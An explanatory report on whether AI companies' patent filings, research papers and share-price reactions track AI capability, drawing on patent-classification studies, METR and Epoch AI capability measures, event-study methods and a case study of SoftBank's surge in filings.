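# Patents and published papers by AI companies as indicators of AI progress, and how quickly stock prices absorb them

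## What could patents, papers and share prices tell us about AI progress?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) disclose some of their research in patent applications and papers. A patent lets its holder stop others from using an invention for a limited time. Forecasters use these documents to judge how fast AI is advancing, and investors use them to judge what the companies are worth. A publicly traded company's share price is a running estimate of that worth.

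Both uses depend on a chain of events. A company makes an advance and describes it in a patent or paper, and investors who learn of it buy or sell the company's shares. If each event reliably led to the next, an outsider could infer the state of the technology from the documents or the share price. The outsider wants to know about capability, meaning what AI systems can do on performance tests, rather than how much research their makers produce.

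### Where the chain can break

A company may disclose nothing about an advance and protect it as a trade secret. It has more reason to do this when the advance would help competitors, so the patents and papers that do appear are not a random sample of its research. The same commercial motive can limit what outside assessments disclose. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examined internal evidence on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its broadest conclusions.

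Companies also often disclose work that isn't an advance. They patent minor variations, or ideas they never use, because a large stock of patents helps in negotiations and lawsuits. Researchers publish work that never reaches a product. Even a document that describes a real advance appears after a lag, the time between an advance and its appearance in an indicator or a price.

Share prices are also hard to use as a measure of AI progress. Some leading developers have had no listed shares for most of their history. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentions that Anthropic made its stock market debut only in November 2026. At a conglomerate such as Alphabet, Google's parent, advertising and other businesses also drive the price, so an AI result has to be large to have a visible effect. Investors may misread a technical paper,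 or may have expected its result for months. Greater capability also doesn't always bring greater profit. If competitors can copy a published method cheaply, customers may gain more from it than the inventing company's shareholders, and a major advance could leave that company's share price unchanged.

### What companies file and publish

A patent begins with an application, which describes the invention and lists the exact features over which the applicant wants exclusive rights. The filing date usually determines who has priority when two applicants claim the same thing. The patent office normally keeps the application secret at first and later publishes it, whether or not it eventually grants the patent. During examination, an official searches earlier patents and papers and decides whether the invention is new and more than an obvious step from what people already knew. Applicants often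 narrow their claims at this point, and some give up. If the examiner is satisfied, the office grants the patent, which gives the applicant the exclusive rights.

A patent applies only in the territory of the office that granted it, so companies often file for one invention in several countries, and these applications together form a patent family. Suppose a company files for one invention in the United States, Europe, Japan and China, and two of the four offices grant a patent. A researcher could count four applications, two grants or one family. A count of grants by year depends partly on how quickly examiners work, while a count by filing date is closer to when the research was done.

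Company research papers come in several forms:

- A preprint is a paper that its authors post publicly, usually on the website arXiv, before any peer review.
- A conference paper has passed review by other researchers. In AI, conferences such as NeurIPS play the part that journals play in most sciences.
- A technical report is a company's own account of a model or method, often released together with a product. The company decides how much to reveal.
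- A system card accompanies the release of a model and covers its test results, its risks and the safeguards around it. It can be long and detailed about behaviour while containing little on how the company built the model.

The same research can appear in more than one version, with different contents. METR's researchers first posted a paper on the length of tasks that AI can complete as a preprint in March 2025. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the example of a leading model, with a task length of around 50 minutes. The NeurIPS version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, instead gives OpenAI's o3, at around 110 minutes. Counting both versions would count one project twice, and dating the o3 figure to March 2025 would make progress look earlier than it was.

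### Measuring capability without counting research

Testing whether patents and papers follow AI capability requires a measure of capability that does not depend on them. Two such measures are widely used.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from a research group that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. No single benchmark works for long, since early models fail nearly all of a hard one and later models answer nearly all of an easy one. The solution comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a related index of mathematics benchmarks:

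P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. If its ability is two units above the difficulty and a = 1, the chance is about 88%. Because the method estimates abilities and difficulties together, it can place two models on one scale even if they were never run on the same test, as long as other models link the tests.

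On the ECI scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the frontier, meaning the models that set a new record on release, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. That month OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Models without this ability had improved by 6 points a year between GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster trend line, which Epoch fitted to models up to June 2026, reaches 166 in late September 2026. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 at about that time, with Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Re-estimation can shift a model's score by about a point, so the match with the trend is a little less exact than it looks.

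METR's measure has a more concrete unit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs the AI model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the model's success to the human time. In simplified form:

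P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and k sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. With k = 1, a task four times as long as the horizon has a 20% chance of success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people; AI systems usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

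The horizon has grown exponentially, though the estimated rate depends on the period and the tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The newest measurements use much longer tasks and come from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026. Citing an account in The Information, Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the leading models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

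| Measure | Period | Growth of the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| ECI, non-reasoning models | March 2023 to February 2025 | 6 points a year |
| ECI, reasoning models | since September 2024 | 14 points a year |
| METR time horizon | 2019 to 2025 | doubling about every 7 months |
| METR time horizon, 228 tasks | since 2023, as of January 2026 | doubling every 131 days |
| METR time horizon, 228 tasks | since 2024, as of January 2026 | doubling every 89 days |
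| METR time horizon, longer tasks | November 2026 update | doubling about every 3.6 months |

The November figure of about 110 days is longer than the 89 days METR had estimated in January for the period since 2024. Because the tasks changed, the difference isn't reliable evidence of a slowdown.

Estimates of how fast AI time horizons are growing are more reliable than estimates of the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Increasing the horizon by the same factor is also not always equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take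 them 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Lewis (2026) goes further in *General capability*, arguing that no existing scale of AI capability has equal units like degrees Celsius. If that is right, and Fithian's result is a good reason to think so, it makes little sense to ask whether patents grow "at the same rate" as capability. For example, the ECI frontier rises in a straight line over the same years that the time horizon multiplies. It is more useful to ask whether a surge in patents or papers coincides with a surge in capability, and whether the companies with the most patents or papers also have the best models.

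Both measures lean towards work that a computer can check. Epoch AI found an acceleration in three of the four measures it studied, and all three were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models do less well on tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reported that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for employees, including the two with the highest ECI scores. METR's public record also leaves out unreleased models, so a secret advance can be missing from the measure of capability as well as from the patents and papers.

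### Prices, information and abnormal returns

The efficient market hypothesis is the claim that share prices reflect available information. In 1970, the economist Eugene Fama popularised a division of the hypothesis into three forms. In the weak form, prices reflect all the information in past prices, so charts of earlier movements do not help to predict returns. In the semi-strong form, prices reflect all public information, including published patents and papers. In the strong form, they also reflect private information, such as an unpublished result that only a company's employees know.

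Under the semi-strong form, the share price reflects a new AI preprint as soon as it is public, so an investor who reads it the following week gains no advantage. Under the strong form, the price would have moved when the researchers got the result. Few economists accept the strong form literally, since people do profit from inside information.

An event study measures how a price responds to dated news. The researcher estimates what the share would have returned without the news and subtracts that from what it did return. The difference is the abnormal return. Suppose that a share falls 6% on the day a competitor publishes a paper, while the market as a whole falls 1%. In the past the share has moved 1.2% for each 1% move in the market. The expected return was therefore 1.2 × (−1%) = −1.2%, and the abnormal return is:

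−6% − (−1.2%) = −4.8%

Researchers estimate the sensitivity, which they call beta, from a period before the event. They also check how much the abnormal return varies on ordinary days. A fall of 4.8% is unusual if the standard deviation is 2 percentage points, but could easily be chance if it is 4 points. Averaging over many events reduces this noise. With 100 independent events and a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of the average is 0.2 points. The method therefore suits large collections of patents better than a single famous paper.

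The arithmetic doesn't prove that the paper caused the fall, because the company may have announced poor sales on the same day. Subtracting the market's return can also remove part of the effect. Large technology companies make up much of the main American share indices, so an AI paper that hurts them all will lower the index too. And prices respond only to surprises. If a result is worth $10 a share and investors already thought it 80% likely, confirmation should add only $2.

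Whether the price moved quickly and whether it moved by the right amount are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Suppose the 4.8% fall takes ten minutes and the price then stays level for a year. The response was quick, but whether it was correct depends on how much profit the company will lose to its competitor. Traders who all misread the paper in the same way could produce the same chart. A slow response may also end at a sensible price.

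Measuring how quickly share prices respond to a paper or patent requires prices from the minutes or days around its publication, while judging whether the response was the right size requires later evidence, such as the company's profits or its returns over the following months. If shares tend to keep moving in the same direction after their first response, that response was too small, which economists call underreaction. If they tend to reverse, it was too large. A drift after one paper proves little, because other news about the company arrives in the following months, but the same drift after hundreds of papers would be much harder to attribute to coincidence.

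## How are AI patents and papers identified and counted?

Patent offices have no official category for AI. They sort inventions with classification codes, most of which describe a technical field or a use, and one patent can carry several. Some codes cover techniques such as neural networks, but an AI system that reads X-rays may be classified mainly under medical imaging. Codes also change slowly, which *Mapping technological innovation dynamics in artificial intelligence domains*, a global study of AI patents, gives as one reason why a search by code alone misses relevant work.

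Researchers choose their own definitions of AI. Economists at the US Patent and Trademark Office use a broad definition with eight components: machine learning, computer vision, speech, natural language processing, knowledge processing, planning and control, evolutionary computation (methods that imitate natural selection) and AI hardware. This definition covers technology much older than the large language models that many people now associate with AI. For example, a route planner from the 1990s could qualify under planning and control.

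### Four ways to find AI patents

Once researchers have a definition, they need a way to apply it to millions of documents. There are four main methods:

- A keyword search looks for terms such as "neural network" or "robot" in the text. It is simple to run, but a list from 2018 is unlikely to include "large language model".
- A combined search uses both keywords and classification codes. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and trademarks, adopted this method in 2019. OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* (2025) presents a newer version that takes account of generative AI and is easier to update.
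- A citation search selects patents that cite AI research papers. It favours fields in which applicants cite a lot of science.
- A trained classifier is a machine learning model that learns from labelled examples and then estimates the probability that any other patent involves AI. The US patent office used one to build its AI Patent Dataset, which now covers 15.4 million patents and published applications from 1976 to 2023.

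*Measuring artificial intelligence* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2025) applied a version of each method to US patents granted from 1990 to 2019. About 732,000 patents were flagged as AI by at least one method, but only 10,062 of them (1.37%) were flagged by all four.

That figure exaggerates the disagreement a little. The keyword search found only 54,145 patents, so the four methods could not have agreed on more than about 7% of the total. Even so, fewer than one in five of the keyword patents appeared in all three of the other samples. Hötte and colleagues also compared the samples two at a time, dividing the number of patents in both by the number in either. No pair scored above about 20%, the score two samples of 100,000 patents would get if they shared about 33,000.

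The choice of method also changes the apparent history of AI:

| Method | AI patents found, 1990–2019 | Growth, 2000–2009 | Growth, 2010–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 54,145 | 39% | 377% |
| Citations to AI science | 178,004 | 132% | 91% |
| WIPO's codes and keywords | 158,652 | 121% | 302% |
| Patent office's classifier | 595,047 | 116% | 107% |

AI patenting takes off in the 2010s in the keyword sample, but its growth slows slightly in the patent office's sample. Part of the surge in the keyword sample may come from a change in vocabulary, since the keyword list concentrates on terms that became popular after the mid-2000s. An inventor who wrote "statistical method" in 1998 might have written "machine learning" for the same thing in 2018. The patent office's sample is broad, including 16.6% of all US patents in 2019, so its growth partly follows that of computing in general.

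The ranking of companies is more stable at the top than further down. IBM came first under every method, with between 5% and 9% of the AI patents that companies held, and Microsoft and Google were always in the top five. Fanuc, a Japanese maker of industrial robots, came fourth in the keyword sample, which includes robotics terms, and Apple came fourth in the citation sample, but neither made the top ten in any other sample. Samsung was in the top five in every sample except the citation sample, where it missed the top ten. Most companies below the leading three each held 1% or 2% of the patents, so a small change in the sample can reorder them.

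### Precision and recall

Hötte and colleagues did not try to decide which method is best. Testing accuracy requires people to read a sample of patents and label each one as AI or not. Researchers then calculate two rates:

precision = true AI patents flagged / all patents flagged

recall = true AI patents flagged / all true AI patents

Low precision means many of the flagged patents have nothing to do with AI, while low recall means the method misses many AI patents. A narrow keyword search tends to have high precision and low recall.

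Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, put the patent office's classifier at 40.5% precision and 37.5% recall. They built a new one by training PatentSBERTa, a language model for patent texts, on examples from the office's own dataset, and reported 97.0% precision and 91.3% recall. If there were 1,000 true AI patents, those rates would produce the following results:

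| | Patent office's classifier | Fang and colleagues' classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True AI patents found | 375 | 913 |
| True AI patents missed | 625 | 87 |
| Other patents wrongly flagged | 551 | 28 |
| Total flagged | 926 | 941 |

The totals are almost the same, although more than half of the patents in the first column's total are wrong. Pairolero, Giczy and colleagues (2025), in *The artificial intelligence patent dataset (AIPD) 2023 update*, explain why this can happen. Both rates have the same numerator, so:

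patents flagged = true AI patents × recall / precision

When a classifier's precision and recall are equal, it wrongly includes as many patents as it misses, so the total is correct even if both rates are poor. Such a classifier can be good enough for counting all AI patents in a year. It is much less suitable for comparing companies, because the errors may not be spread evenly among them. For example, a company with many patents on ordinary data processing could have far more than its share of patents wrongly counted as AI.

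The gap between the two classifiers is probably smaller than these rates suggest, because the rates come from different tests. The patent office's researchers measured the lower pair themselves, for the first version of their dataset in 2021. They used 368 documents that patent examiners had labelled and that were not in the training data. The published rates imply that 40 of these documents were about AI and that the classifier found 15 of them. With only 40 AI documents, chance could move the recall by about 15 percentage points in either direction.

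Fang and colleagues tested their classifier on examples held back from the office's training data. Most of these are easy to classify because the office took its AI examples from narrow searches likely to return only AI patents, and its other examples from patents with no close citation or family link to the first group. In manual checks, about 92% of the labels were correct. A classifier can score 97% on such patents and still do badly on ambiguous patents that fall between the two groups.

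A second comparison by Fang and colleagues is more persuasive. They used the patents flagged by both classifiers as a reliable core, then counted citations between that core and the patents flagged by only one. After adjusting for group size, they found that patents flagged only by the new classifier had stronger citation links to the core in every subfield than those flagged only by the other. The new classifier reads text and doesn't use citations, so this result isn't built into how it selects patents. Its patents also mostly used vocabulary closer to the core's, but that is weaker evidence, since a classifier trained on text is likely to pick similar text. The new classifier is probably the better of the two, with precision below 97% on patents in general.

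The patent office had already replaced its 2021 version when Fang and colleagues published their criticism. Pairolero and colleagues had described the update more than a year earlier. The updated classifier uses a newer language model and trains on more borderline cases. Pairolero and colleagues could not repeat the original test because they had added its 368 documents to the new training data, so they had people label documents on which the two versions disagreed. On 30 such documents, the update achieved 68% precision and 79% recall, against 50% and 21% for the original.

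In a less encouraging check, three reviewers read 300 documents that only the updated version had flagged, and judged 39% of them to be about AI. The rate ranged from 20% for one reviewer to 59% for another, although each read a different set of documents. Many applications describe moving and processing data with ordinary program logic, and it is hard to say at what point this becomes AI. Even the office's specialist examiners achieved only 35% precision and 82% recall on a random sample of documents. A classifier's accuracy on borderline cases can't be measured precisely if experts can't label those cases consistently.

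The total also depends on a cut-off that the researcher chooses. The updated dataset gives each document a probability for each of the eight components and normally counts it as AI if any of those probabilities is at least 50%. At that cut-off, it identifies about 50% more AI documents a year than the original version. Raising the cut-off to 93% brings the total back to roughly the old level, but with a different set of documents. Of the 2.6 million documents flagged as AI by at least one version at the 50% cut-off, 55% were flagged by only one.

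### Applications, grants and families

Even if everyone agreed on which inventions were AI, the total for a given year would depend on the unit of counting. Suppose that companies file for 100 AI inventions in one year, 80 of them only in their home country and 20 at home and in three other countries. There are then:

- 160 applications
- 100 patent families
- 20 international families, meaning families with applications in at least two countries
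- perhaps 70 grants, mostly for inventions from earlier years

International families are useful for comparing countries, because applicants rarely pay to file abroad unless they expect an invention to be valuable. However, the measure leaves out good inventions by companies that sell only at home. Researchers at the US patent office also use a national version of "family", which groups related applications within a single jurisdiction.

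The differences are just as large in real data. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, uses codes and keywords to count AI patents. According to Pairolero and colleagues, it counted just over 10,000 patents worldwide for 2020 but around 65,000 applications. The patent office's original dataset, with a cut-off of 35%, has nearly 150,000 AI documents for the same year from the United States alone. That dataset uses a broader definition and includes both published applications and grants, so one invention can appear twice.

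Comparisons between countries change with the unit too. Using their own classifier, Fang and colleagues found that China's patent office granted 183,302 AI patents in 2023, almost four times the US office's 48,197. But AI's share of all grants was about the same, at 20.5% in China and 21.2% in the United States. These figures count patents by the office that granted them, so they don't show what Chinese and American companies invented. Canon, Samsung and Sony, none of them American, are among the six largest holders of AI patents from the US office. Adding the two offices' grants together would also count twice any invention patented in both countries.

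### Assigning papers and patents to companies

AI papers are as hard to define as AI patents. A researcher can count all papers from the main AI conferences, or use the subject categories that authors choose when they post on arXiv. Both methods can miss a protein study that uses machine learning and appears in a biology journal. To find such papers, some dataset builders train a classifier on arXiv papers with known categories and apply it to papers published elsewhere.

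The next step is to link each document to a company. A patent normally names its owner, while a paper lists its authors and their employers. Both can contain spelling variants and the names of subsidiaries, so researchers have to match the spellings and decide, for instance, whether to count work from Google DeepMind under Google, Alphabet or a separate entry. Affiliations can also mislead, because a professor with a part-time job at a company may list both employers, and an author may have moved to a competitor by the time the paper appears.

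Papers written jointly with universities can be counted in more than one way. Suppose that one Google researcher and three researchers from one university write a paper. Under full counting, Google and the university each get credit for one paper. Under fractional counting by author, Google gets a quarter of a paper. Full counting measures how many projects a company took part in, but it favours companies that often collaborate, and adding up the companies' and universities' totals gives more papers than exist. Fractional counting avoids this double counting, but it assumes that every author contributed equally.

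The best-known attempt to combine data on AI papers, patents and hiring by company is the Private-sector AI-Related Activity Tracker (PARAT), built by the Emerging Technology Observatory, a CSET project. beSpacific's blog post *Private-Sector AI Indicators Dataset* describes the underlying data, which include the number of AI articles each company's employees have published. That wording suggests full counting, in which a joint paper counts once for each company that employs one of its authors.

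PARAT's main table covers 691 companies, and their ranks vary greatly by measure. In one snapshot, Amazon ranked from 1st to 17th and Tencent from 2nd to 65th. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls papers, patents and job postings "imperfect proxies" for research, invention and hiring. It also warns that delays in the data particularly affect new companies and those that have recently begun to publish or patent more. A young AI developer could therefore look much less active than it is.

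CSET's *PARAT* no longer provides current figures. Its developers announced on its code page that they would take the tool off the website in early May 2026. They left the existing data available but stopped updating it. The patent office's dataset covers documents only up to 2023, according to its August 2025 catalogue entry, USPTO's *The Artificial Intelligence Patent Dataset (AIPD) for Academia and Researchers*. The dataset therefore ends before the faster rise in capability that Epoch AI measured from 2024 onwards.

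## Do patent counts follow AI capability?

Although AI patenting and capability have both accelerated in recent years, they are less closely linked than they appear. Several of the companies with the best AI models hold very few AI patents.

### The companies with the most patents

WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026) ranks the owners of patent families in generative AI, meaning AI that produces content such as text, images or computer code. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group, comes first with 2,985 families published between 2014 and 2025. Ping An, a Chinese insurer, is third, and State Grid, a Chinese electricity company, is sixth. OpenAI, which had 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025, is not in the top 25.

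*AI Patents Break 100,000 Grants Milestone* (2026), by IFI CLAIMS, which sells patent data, covers recent applications instead of accumulated patent families. It lists 27 US applications by OpenAI and seven by Anthropic in 2025. IFI CLAIMS found none by the Chinese developer DeepSeek or by xAI, a subsidiary of SpaceX. The table combines the two sources, with a dash where the source gives no figure.

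| Company | Generative AI families, 2014–2025 | US AI applications, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | 2,985 | – |
| Tencent | 2,702 | – |
| Ping An | 2,240 | – |
| State Grid | 1,144 | – |
| Alphabet (Google) | 1,083 | 671 |
| Microsoft | 865 | 585 |
| Alibaba | 805 | 4 |
| Samsung | 777 | 682 |
| OpenAI | 35 (all filings) | 27 |
| Anthropic | – | 7 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0 |
| xAI | – | 0 |

Samsung filed almost 100 times as many US patent applications as Anthropic, whose models were close to the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index in autumn 2026. Samsung employs far more people, which explains some of the gap, but the counts would still badly mislead anyone who used them to find the best models.

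A high position in the ranking suggests that a company is investing in AI. Google has both a large patent portfolio and leading models, and Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance, all in the top 25, build their own large language models. But a high position is weak evidence of how good a company's models are.

Publication delays can't explain OpenAI's low total. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing, so a count from late 2025 should include most of what OpenAI filed up to early 2024, more than a year after it released ChatGPT. The same delay means that IFI CLAIMS's July 2026 report can't include most applications filed in late 2025, so its "2025" applications are probably those published that year, and many of them describe work from 2023 or 2024.

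### Why SoftBank filed so many

WIPO links SoftBank's rise to its wider investment in AI. The company is building data centres, is one of OpenAI's largest financial backers and has developed a Japanese language model called Sarashina. This investment doesn't explain why SoftBank filed thousands of patent applications in a single year. Nearly all of the 2,985 families date from 2023 and were published in 2025. Given the 18-month delay between filing and publication, SoftBank must have filed most of them in the second half of 2023, just after it began an unusual drive to collect ideas.

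SoftBank's founder, Masayoshi Son, described this drive at the shareholders' meeting on 21 June 2023. According to SoftBank Group's transcript, he had produced 630 inventions, most of them about AI that would far exceed human intelligence. He would wake at three or four in the morning, write an idea in a notebook and send a photograph of it to the office. Staff worked in three shifts, including at weekends, and replied within five minutes to start the filing process.

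Employees contributed far more ideas. A SoftBank contest on uses of generative AI drew 52,000 entries in ten days, with ¥25 million in prizes shared among about 3,000 people. The company then ran the contest every month. *SoftBank's AI Initiatives*, by two SoftBank executives (Makizono and Tamba, 2023), puts the total at more than 110,000 ideas by December.

Even if SoftBank had filed each of Son's 630 inventions as a separate generative AI family, they would account for only about a fifth of the 2,985 families. The contests could easily have supplied the rest, since about 2% of the employees' ideas would have been enough. This link is inferred from the dates and numbers rather than documented, but it fits the timing much better than a sudden research breakthrough does.

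The subject matter of SoftBank's patent applications also suggests that patent counts don't follow AI capability. Sonoda & Kobayashi's *IP News Bulletin for Japan and China August 2026* (2026), from a Japanese law firm, counted 252 published SoftBank cases in Japan in 2023, 10,600 in 2025 and 18,315 in 2026 by August, whether or not they involved generative AI. For comparison, Toyota had the most published applications in Japan in 2024, with 5,825. About 88% of SoftBank's applications from 2025 and 2026 were in class G06Q, which covers information technology for administration, commerce, finance and management. Only 15% were in the class for digital data processing, which is more relevant to machine learning. An application can be in both classes.

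Japan's patent office does not grant patents for business ideas alone, but a business idea implemented with information technology can qualify. For example, a system in which a chatbot reschedules missed deliveries might qualify even if the chatbot is ordinary. Most of SoftBank's applications therefore probably cover uses of AI rather than improvements to AI models.

Sonoda & Kobayashi also describe a 2025 contest in which students submitted ideas using generative AI for a top prize of ¥10 million. Under the rules, any new intellectual property went to SoftBank. The contest came too late to explain the 2023 filings, but it could add to the count in later years.

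Even SoftBank keeps some inventions secret. Son told shareholders that the company would turn some into products without patenting them, because publication would reveal them to competitors. The published patent families may therefore leave out some of the ideas Son considered most valuable.

One company's filing policy can change a country's apparent position in AI. WIPO counted 398 generative AI patent families from inventors in Japan in 2023 and 3,835 in 2025, growth of 210% a year. Without SoftBank's filings, the 2025 figure would have been roughly 860 and growth about 47% a year.

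### Patenting and capability since 2023

WIPO counted about 14,000 generative AI patent families published worldwide in 2023, 18,862 in 2024 and 37,808 in 2025. Annual growth rose from about 35% in 2024 to 100% in 2025. Capability on Epoch AI's index also began to rise faster in this period, when the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024.

The two accelerations look unrelated once we account for the publication delay. A patent family published in 2025 after the usual 18 months was filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024, before the first reasoning models came out. Some applicants, especially in China, ask for earlier publication, so part of the surge was filed more recently. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 more easily explains most of the surge, because it persuaded many companies that generative AI would be commercially valuable. WIPO gives the same explanation.

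Other patent series grew at very different rates over the same two years:

| Series | 2023 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI families, worldwide | about 14,000 | 37,808 | +170% |
| Generative AI families published in at least two jurisdictions | 1,931 | 3,297 | +71% |
| Generative AI families, US inventors | about 1,185 | over 4,380 | +270% |
| All AI families, worldwide | about 230,000 | over 435,000 | about +90% |
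| US grants of AI patents | – | – | about −7% |

The last row comes from IFI CLAIMS, and the 2023 total for all AI families is calculated from WIPO's figures for generative AI families and their share of the total. Generative AI families from US inventors almost quadrupled, but a forecaster who watched only US grants would have concluded that AI was slowing down just as capability began to improve faster.

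Applicants are more selective about international families, so the slower growth of these families suggests that some of the worldwide surge consists of inventions with modest commercial value. This evidence isn't conclusive, because companies often file at home first and some of the 2025 families will later become international.

Patent counts can fall while a technology improves. The number of generative AI patent families involving speech, voice or music fell in 2024, although companies were releasing better voice assistants and music generators. WIPO suggests that voice systems increasingly run on general language models, so their patents may have moved into other categories.

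### Patents, researchers and computing power over five decades

*Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) uses data going back about fifty years. Over that period, the annual numbers of AI patents and papers doubled about every ten years, while the computing power available doubled about every two. Douglas and Verstyuk wanted to know why research output had grown so much more slowly than computing.

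Their explanation uses a production function, an equation that economists use to relate inputs to output:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is research output, such as the number of patents in a year. K is the stock of computing power, L is the number of researchers, and A is productivity, which covers everything else. The exponent α sets how strongly output depends on computing power. Doubling computing power would double output if α were 1 and leave it unchanged if α were 0.

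Douglas and Verstyuk estimated K from US spending on computers, the falling price of computation and how quickly old machines lose value. They used the number of Americans employed as computer scientists or systems analysts as L. They derived α from workers' share of income rather than fitting it to the patent data. Economic theory implies that, in a competitive market, workers' share of an industry's income equals the exponent on labour. In the US scientific research and development industry, pay was about 80% of the value produced, so the exponent on labour is 0.8 and α is 0.2.

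The ratio between the two growth rates then follows from a short calculation. Computing power doubles every two years, which is half a doubling a year. Its contribution to output is:

0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 doublings a year

That is one doubling every ten years, as observed. The calculation holds the number of researchers and their productivity constant. If the number of researchers also grew by 2% a year, output would double in about eight years.

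In the equation, 10% more computing power raises output by about 2%, while 10% more researchers raise it by about 8%. Douglas and Verstyuk conclude that people have underrated the contribution of researchers, and that it will matter more if the price of computation stops falling so quickly. They still think growth in computing power contributed most to past progress, because it was much faster than growth in the number of researchers.

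The weight of 0.8 is the least secure part of this argument. It comes from an industry that includes many kinds of research besides AI, and it assumes that pay reflects what workers contribute. The same method would give a much higher α for an AI developer that spent more on computing than on salaries. Douglas and Verstyuk note some support from machine learning experiments, in which a model's performance typically scales as computing power raised to an exponent between 0.05 and 0.15. But those experiments measure one type of model's performance on one task, not the output of a whole research field.

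The ten-year doubling also doesn't show that growth has sped up. Performance on AI benchmarks has, by their measures, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, and patents have grown equally fast since 2012. On its face, this is good evidence that patents follow capability. Growth may have sped up partly because AI received a larger share of all computing power, a share the model assumes is constant. Nvidia's revenue, for instance, rose from 3% of US investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

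The match between patents and benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because the main benchmark index partly measures research activity. The index, which combines results from 8,858 pairs of tasks and datasets, rises when a model beats an earlier record. But it also depends on how many benchmarks researchers add or update, and it gives more weight to benchmarks with more submissions. More research could therefore raise both the index and the number of patents, even if the best models improved no faster. The patent counts may also be inflated, because they come from a search for the phrase "artificial intelligence", which became more fashionable after 2012.

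The model accounts for 93% of the variation in the patent series (R² = 0.93), but almost any two quantities that grow steadily for decades will fit each other well. A better test would be whether patenting speeds up or slows down when capability does, but 25 observations, some ten years apart, are too few for that test.

### Predicting improvement from patent citations

The best case for patents as a measure of progress relies on their citations of earlier patents, which form a network for tracing how ideas develop. Christopher Magee, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and colleagues have used these citations to estimate how fast technologies improve.

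*Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data* (Benson and Magee, 2015) compares patent data for 28 technologies with how fast each technology improved. The rates of improvement came from decades of performance figures, such as the energy that a battery stores per kilogram. Most technologies improved roughly exponentially, at rates from about 3% to about 65% a year. A measure that combined how often a technology's patents were cited and how soon had a correlation of 0.76 with the rate of improvement, so it accounted for about 58% of the variation in those rates.

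Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating Technology Performance Improvement Rates by Mining Patent Data*, developed a measure based on each patent's position in the network. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Count the earlier patents that lead to a given patent through a chain of citations, and the later patents that a chain of citations connects back to it.
2. Multiply the two numbers. A patent with 40 predecessors and 25 successors connects 1,000 pairs of earlier and later patents.
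3. Compare the result with what the patent would score in randomly rearranged versions of the network. This adjusts for advantages such as age, because an old patent has had more time to gain successors.
4. Average the adjusted scores of all the patents in a technology, then convert the average into a yearly rate of improvement with a formula fitted to technologies whose rates are known.

A technology scores highly if its patents lie on many of the routes along which ideas have spread. A high score predicts fast improvement, possibly because such a technology can draw on advances in many other fields. The researchers tested the measure on 30 technologies by repeatedly fitting the formula to some of them and predicting the others' rates of improvement. The measure was more reliable than the earlier citation measures.

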